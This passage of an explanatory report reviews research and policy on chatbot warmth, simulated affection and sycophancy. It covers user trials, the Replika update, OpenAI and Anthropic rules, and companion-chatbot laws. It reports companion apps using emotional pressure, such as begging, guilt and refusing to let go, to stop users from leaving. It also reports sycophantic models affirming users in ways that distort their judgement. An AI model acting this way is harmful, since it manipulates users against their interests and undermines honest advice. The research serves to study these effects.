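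These data record real use, but they don't show what caused it. For example, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text ones. But when the researchers assigned people to use voice in a separate trial, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional, so people who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice.

### Assigned style and voluntary use

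The trial lasted 28 days and asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, which had a system prompt for a livelier and more emotionally expressive personality. They also assigned one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups in all: personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything the participant liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

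Phang and colleagues' summary reported several differences between the groups. For example, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, once the analysis controlled for how long they had used ChatGPT. However, in the revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

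Controlling for time spent talking can create a difference where none exists, because the researchers didn't assign that time. Suppose an engaging voice leads almost anyone to chat for 20 minutes a day, while only lonely people type to a chatbot for that long. If we compare only people who spent 20 minutes a day, the voice users will look less lonely, even if the voice didn't reduce their loneliness.

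People who used the chatbot more than the trial required tended to end up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had. The correlation between total time and change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. The cause could run either way, since people who were less sociable at the start used ChatGPT slightly more. An event such as a break-up could also lead someone both to withdraw from friends and to talk to a chatbot more.

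The trial provides only weak evidence on whether an engaging style increases use. Most participants used ChatGPT little more than the required minimum. Among the 10% who used it most, the largest group had the engaging voice and could choose their own topics, but that 10% included only about 98 people across nine groups.

Dropout is another measure of continued use. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The nine groups ended with an average of 109 people, and the smallest had 99, so if they started at roughly equal size, no style had a much higher dropout rate than the others.

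On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the trial could also easily have missed an effect of style smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation.

### A little affection works better than a lot

Kirk and colleagues varied affection much more precisely by using steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make Meta's Llama 3.1 70B more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, talked about themselves and expressed interest in a shared bond. Steering strength ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), and 0 was the ordinary model.

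Each of the 2,028 adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it on scales from 0 to 100. On average, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the reserved ones, but no more helpful. They liked the moderate version, at +0.5, more than the version at +1, although the latter's answers were still coherent. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, which is closer to the most popular strength than the ordinary Llama model was.

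People found the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell over that time, while ratings of the reserved ones rose. A company that chose its default personality from first impressions would overestimate how much people would enjoy simulated affection a month later.

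Attachment didn't wear off in the same way. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. After the month, people who had used these versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

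At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 per cent did. This is one of the study's few measures of attachment that required people to do something. The moderate version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest one also got many, so the relationship-seeking versions as a group had no clear advantage.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependency. They found it in 23 per cent of participants. Some of those people would have fitted the pattern through random changes in their ratings, so the comparison between versions is more informative. Roughly 25 per cent of people who used a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, compared with 21 per cent of those who used a reserved one, a difference of about one person in every 23.

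People's mood after a chat was 2.5 points better with the affectionate versions, although this benefit also shrank. Over the month, affection had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

### Feeling understood

People can feel cared for by an assistant that doesn't declare affection. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o that had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the third challenged the user. After one conversation, people felt the sycophantic version gave them more understanding and care than the neutral one (d = 0.54), but no more useful information. Earlier in the study, people had said they wanted understanding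 and care from friends and family much more than from AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants either discussed a personal matter with an assistant 12 times or were in a control group with no assistant. The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Result for the sycophantic version |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) |
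| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |

These effects are small. People still preferred advice from friends and family, but only slightly. The difference in preference appeared early and stayed about the same, so the study doesn't show people coming to prefer the AI more each week. The table uses the neutral version as its baseline, so it doesn't show whether the sycophantic version lowered social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

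Ibrahim and colleagues think that people became less satisfied because the assistant made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. With the neutral version, participants felt understood by other people 0.56 points more than by the AI. With the sycophantic version, the gap was 0.13. The narrower gap was statistically associated with lower satisfaction, but both measures were self-reported, and someone already unhappy with their friends might also have felt better understood by a chatbot.

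Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt slightly more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood. The studies seem to disagree, but their measures and conversations differed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked right after each conversation, and everyone chose a personal topic. Kirk and colleagues asked once a week, included a feeling of connection in the same score, and had half of their participants discuss politics. People may feel understood after a good talk about their own problems without feeling that a relationship is getting deeper.

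### Trusting the care and doubting it

Most of the 24 people in *Generative Confidants* had decided that AI was worth confiding in, so their accounts are better evidence of why people keep using it than of why they stop. All 24 valued its convenience and personalised advice. Twenty-two described moving from a difficult emotion to a better one during or after a chat. One talked to their partner using a method the AI had taught them, and said the situation improved.

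Many participants' trust grew as they learned to shape the AI's replies. One felt "unseen" by the AI, rewrote the prompt, and felt "more seen" in the next diary entry. Comfort can still help when the user has written the instructions for it, just as it can when people tell their friends what kind of comfort they need.

Eleven people described using the AI more often or feeling closer to it over time. For one of them, using it had become a habit after six months, and the conversation now started "kind of automatically".

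Participants had other concerns besides false affection. Thirteen worried about misleading or inappropriate answers, and one of them had been confiding in a Character.AI bot when it began to flirt. Twelve mentioned sycophancy, dependence or isolation, and some of them suspected that companies avoid contradicting customers for fear of losing them. A participant who had come to think of the AI as perhaps a best friend also said that it didn't understand them "on a semantic or an emotional level". This person could value the AI's companionship without believing that it understood them, much as people can enjoy a compliment they don't believe.

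### When a companion won't say goodbye

Researchers have measured what users of companion apps do when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, chat for four exchanges and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app and counted those that used emotional pressure to prolong the chat.

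PolyBuzz did this in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.AI in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. The average for these five apps is 37.4 per cent, but the sixth, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did it. The tactic is therefore common in companion apps but not inevitable. No human user sent the 1,200 farewells, although De Freitas and colleagues describe them as real, and the apps might respond differently to someone who had used them for months.

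In an experiment, 1,161 people then talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent it a farewell. It replied either with a simple goodbye or with one of five kinds of pressure taken from the apps. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a goodbye followed by one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

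| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
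| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. People stayed mainly because they were curious, and some sent extra messages because they were angry, but enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were simply being polite to the chatbot, including one who offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

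The reply most effective at keeping people in the chat, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", expresses no feeling, so affection was not what worked best. Unlike the plain goodbye, that reply also invites an answer. A neutral question might therefore have prolonged the chat too, but the experiment didn't test one.

The begging reply is the clearest example of simulated affection, but it gained the least time and raised the intention to quit by 24 points. The hint gained the most time without raising that intention, which makes it more attractive to a company and harder for users to object to. Neither experiment measured whether people came back. According to De Freitas and colleagues, companion apps have long sessions but lose many users in the long run, so extra time in one session is poor evidence of continued use.

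### When a companion changes

People can also lose an affectionate companion without choosing to leave it. In February 2023, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors, Replika removed erotic role-play for everyone. Companions that had returned their users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts on Replika forums from before and after the change.

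Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. A request for a refund is a stronger sign of leaving than a complaint, but the researchers had no records of cancellations. The posts also came from people who cared enough about their companion to join a forum. In a separate survey of 101 such users, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. In March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

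To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold and rejected them expected to mourn at a level of 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8 for those whose companion hadn't changed. When people could go back to the old version, the figure for a cold companion fell to 39, still well above 8. People whose companion was unchanged expected to mourn slightly more when they had this option, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

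In another imagined update, the companion could talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Users agreed that this made it more capable, but they still rated their expected mourning at 40. For them, the affection had apparently depended on being meant for one person.

### Who finds it false, and do they leave?

There is more evidence about which kinds of affection put people off than about who reacts this way. Intense affection did worse than moderate affection in Kirk and colleagues' trial. In the farewell experiments, begging and physical restraint did worse than a hint. Participants in one of them later described the chatbot on Reddit as "clingy" and "possessive", and one said it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who threatened suicide. In all these cases the assistant claimed a closer relationship than the person had agreed to, sometimes after only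 15 minutes.

Coldness can also put people off. Among people who said goodbye to Kirk and colleagues' coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Lonelier people had more emotional conversations in the OpenAI and MIT trial, so they may also be the most open to affection. But the effects of Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, so isolated people may not be the only ones who respond to it.

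None of these studies recorded what people do in daily life when a chatbot's affection starts to annoy them. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial could write custom instructions, but the researchers left the effects of personalising the assistant to future work. Kirk and colleagues chose steering partly because participants can't easily override it by asking for a different style. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions for a few minutes, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. The other 45.4 per cent preferred an assistant that affirmed them less. Some participants in Skjuve and colleagues' study also wanted a less human assistant.

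Many people probably neither stop using the chatbot nor open its settings. One participant in *Generative Confidants* asked the AI to talk more conversationally, and it replied at length, comparing itself to a friend chatting over a cup of tea. When the participant asked it to write less, it answered, "Got it. Short and sweet. What's up?", and the participant thanked it.

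## Who should decide how warm or flattering an assistant may be?

Suppose the dog groomer writes in her custom instructions, "Tell me my ideas are brilliant. I get enough criticism at work." She is an adult, she pays for the assistant, and she knows what she is asking for. Whether it should comply depends on how much control people should have over their assistants and how flattery affects them and others. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published general rules relevant to her request. Legislators have mostly dealt with narrower matters, such as whether a chatbot must disclose that it isn't human.

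### The case for user choice

People want different things from an assistant. Only a little over half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison preferred the assistant that affirmed them most, so any single default would have disappointed a large group. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025, it said users should be able to adjust the default where this is "safe and feasible". Without such settings, a few employees choose an assistant's personality for hundreds of millions of people according to their own taste, which is part of what the #keep4o protesters objected to.

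OpenAI also has a principled reason to let users choose how warm an assistant is. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that more people can "help shape" over AI controlled by a few. The company would rather respect people's autonomy than judge their morals, so it has little standing to tell the groomer how much encouragement she should want.

Some people have good reasons for wanting encouragement. A writer who has abandoned three novels after harsh early comments may need praise to finish a fourth, and she can ask for criticism once she has a draft. Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study valued an uncritical chatbot while they were coping with trauma or isolation. A rule strict enough to protect the groomer's savings might deprive these people of something useful.

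### The case for limits

One reason to let adults choose is that they can usually tell whether a choice is working. Someone who buys uncomfortable shoes finds out within a day. Flattery interferes with this feedback. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them more certain they were in the right and less willing to make amends. If the groomer says after a month that she is delighted with her flattering assistant, that is weak evidence that it has served her well.

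The user's choice may also affect other people. In the same experiments, people who got an agreeable reply were less likely to apologise to the other person in the conflict. This effect seems to deserve more weight than it usually gets, because the user's autonomy doesn't justify harm to someone who didn't choose the setting.

Companies also have a conflict of interest. Participants were more inclined to return to the agreeable model than to the critical one, so a company could sell more subscriptions by offering flattery and describe the decision as respect for its users.

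A warmth setting that is harmless for nearly everyone could still harm many vulnerable people if enough people use it. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.15 per cent of users send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 per cent show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT's warmth caused the attachment or the symptoms.

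### How each side can reply

Defenders of choice can point out that the measured harms are mostly small and that adults are free to seek out flattering friends. They can also object that Cheng and colleagues assigned people to a flattering model without telling them, whereas someone who asks for praise knows why they are getting it. But warnings about sycophancy have not reliably changed what people conclude from a chatbot's advice, which weakens this objection. Nobody seems to have measured the judgement of people who deliberately turned flattery on, which would settle the matter.

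Defenders of limits answer the complaint about imposed taste by arguing that most users probably never make a lasting change to their assistant, so the company decides for them even if it offers other settings. This suggests choosing the default separately from the available options. A frank default protects people who never open the settings, and an option to soften it respects those who do. But the people who choose the softer option may be the ones flattery harms most.

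The timing of a choice also matters. An instruction the groomer writes when she is calm deserves more respect than a preference the assistant infers from her pleasure at each compliment. She never chose the inferred preference, and the assistant would only be learning what she rewards.

### Choosing the tone but not the honesty

One compromise is to let users set the tone while the company guarantees honest content. The groomer could then choose a gentle or brusque assistant, and either would tell her that twelve bookings a day is unlikely.

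This compromise works only if companies can separate warmth from sycophancy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the two "come from different behaviors in the model" and that the company can train and test them independently. The research partly supports this. A light warmth instruction did not measurably reduce accuracy, but heavy warmth training led to more errors. The compromise therefore looks practical for moderate settings and plain questions of fact, but less reliable for an assistant trained to sound like a best friend.

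An assistant can also mislead without writing anything false, which is a harder problem. Suppose the groomer's plan has five real strengths and three serious faults, and a short answer has room for four points. A gentle assistant could list four strengths. Every sentence would be true, but she would still buy the van. A guarantee of honesty therefore has to cover omitted facts, at least those that would change her decision.

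Companies could test for this by giving the same plan to the assistant under every preset, showing each answer to a different group of readers, and asking whether they would buy the van. If 20 per cent would buy it after reading the Efficient answer and 45 per cent after the Friendly one, the setting has changed more than the tone. Some difference might be acceptable, since readers can misjudge a kind refusal, but a company that promises to change only the tone ought to know how large it is.

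Simulated affection can be a matter of tone or of content. "I'm proud of you" is tone if it only means "well done", but it is a doubtful claim if it means that the assistant has feelings. A user who has set up a fictional partner presumably knows which she is getting, at least at first. OpenAI's own rules on honesty also allow for context. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes the question "Is the tooth fairy real?" The approved answer hedges and avoids spoiling the story, and the example of a bad answer is a flat no, because a parent might be asking with a child listening. A company that accepts this can't rely on a simple rule that tone may vary but content may not.

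The compromise is still a reasonable way to handle the groomer's request. If she wants a rousing toast to her brilliant business, the assistant can write one, since both know it's a toast. If she asks in earnest whether to spend her savings, she needs to hear the faults too, though the assistant can put them kindly.

### What OpenAI commits to

OpenAI's position is close to this compromise but gives users more freedom. The Model Spec of 29 October 2026 lets the assistant's style adapt to what people prefer, whereas in February 2025 OpenAI described a default manner that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

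The company kept a stronger default for objectivity. According to Newsroom America, users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer one from what they seem to want to hear. So the groomer may ask for a one-sided case for buying the van, but she shouldn't get one just because she sounds excited.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users must explicitly override defaults that are user-level principles, while context alone can be enough to override those that are guidelines.

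In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond if she saw consequences she had overlooked or had a chance to think again. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret an angry email. The model can raise this, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made. For the van, this means warning the buyer clearly, then helping with the purchase if she still wants it.

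Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also objects that OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious as though they were matters of style. This second objection is relevant to warmth because caring about a person gives a model a reason to be frank with her, which a caring style alone does not. OpenAI did make care one of the Spec's five values, but it uses the word to mean attending to people's circumstances, following relevant norms and doing dependable work.

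OpenAI's earlier rules dealt more directly with flattery and profit. The 2025 version compared the assistant to a conscientious employee who shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant", but who respects the user's final decision. It also barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. This rule covers what the model does in a conversation, so it doesn't stop the company from choosing a default personality that brings people back.

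OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress, and it reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. That figure measures the model's replies, not whether users became less dependent.

Models don't always meet the aims in these documents. When OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier Spec, GPT-5.3 Instant followed it in 84 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. The researchers wrote the test prompts with help from AI models, and another model graded the responses. Because the prompts were designed to probe each part of the Spec, the failure rates may not apply to ordinary chats. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version either.

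### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It gives users a good deal of control over tone, so they can ask for blunt feedback. It is stricter about honesty and rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

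Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who turns to it for that, but it should also help them find other sources of support. Businesses that build on Claude can give it another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely wants to know.

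Both companies appeal to what users would want if they thought about it. This standard is sensible but hard to check. The model has to estimate the user's considered view from a conversation in which she may be tired, upset or attached to her plan, and the company that trained the model benefits if the estimate favours more chatting.

Microsoft is at an earlier stage, having opened a public consultation in September 2026 on a code of conduct for its own MAI models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 onward, and its main concern is human control over superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

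### Limits for minors

The argument from adult autonomy doesn't apply to children, and companies restrict children more than adults. In January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user is usually active. Accounts classed as under 18 get extra protections, including limits on sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age, for example with a selfie.

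These protections concern content and role-play. A 15-year-old may still get too much praise for an essay.

Age prediction also affects adults it mistakes for minors. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are minors. If the system correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 adults, 45 of the 135 flagged users, or a third, would be adults. They would have to accept a teenager's settings or prove their age.

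Character.AI chose a blunter measure and ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. The company therefore doesn't have to decide how affectionate a teenager's companion may be, but the ban also removes any benefit some teenagers got from these chats, and the company still has to know who is under 18.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Courts might read this definition to include some general-purpose assistants. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

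An early version of the California bill would also have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement. Legislators dropped that provision, which came closer to regulating emotional design than anything in the final act.

New York's companion law, in effect since November 2025, similarly requires regular disclosure and a crisis protocol. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive AI that went much further. A final version appears to have applied since July 2026, and its details may differ.

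| Rules | Disclosure | Restricted features | Emotional design |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, a reminder at least every three hours | Sexually explicit images for known minors | No direct limit on praise or affection |
| New York, companion law | At the start, and at least every three hours in long conversations | None comparable | No direct limit on praise or affection |
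| China, December 2025 draft | Clear notice that the user is talking to AI; a reminder after two hours of continuous use | Emotional companionship for minors only with a guardian's consent | Providers may not aim to replace social contact or create dependence, and must let users leave easily |

The Chinese draft's rule on leaving would apply to the companion apps that pressed people to stay when they said goodbye. The two American laws would mostly allow that tactic, since an app can disclose that it is artificial and still press people to stay. Disclosure helps people who mistake a chatbot for a person, but few of those who enjoy ChatGPT's compliments do. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a plain AI label had no detectable effect on people's judgement.

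Legislators would find excessive praise much harder to regulate than farewells or reminders. An inspector can count how often an app asks a departing user to stay, but to enforce a limit on flattery, a court would have to decide how much praise the groomer's plan deserved. Even the two veteran teachers in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study agreed only moderately about when praise was excessive.
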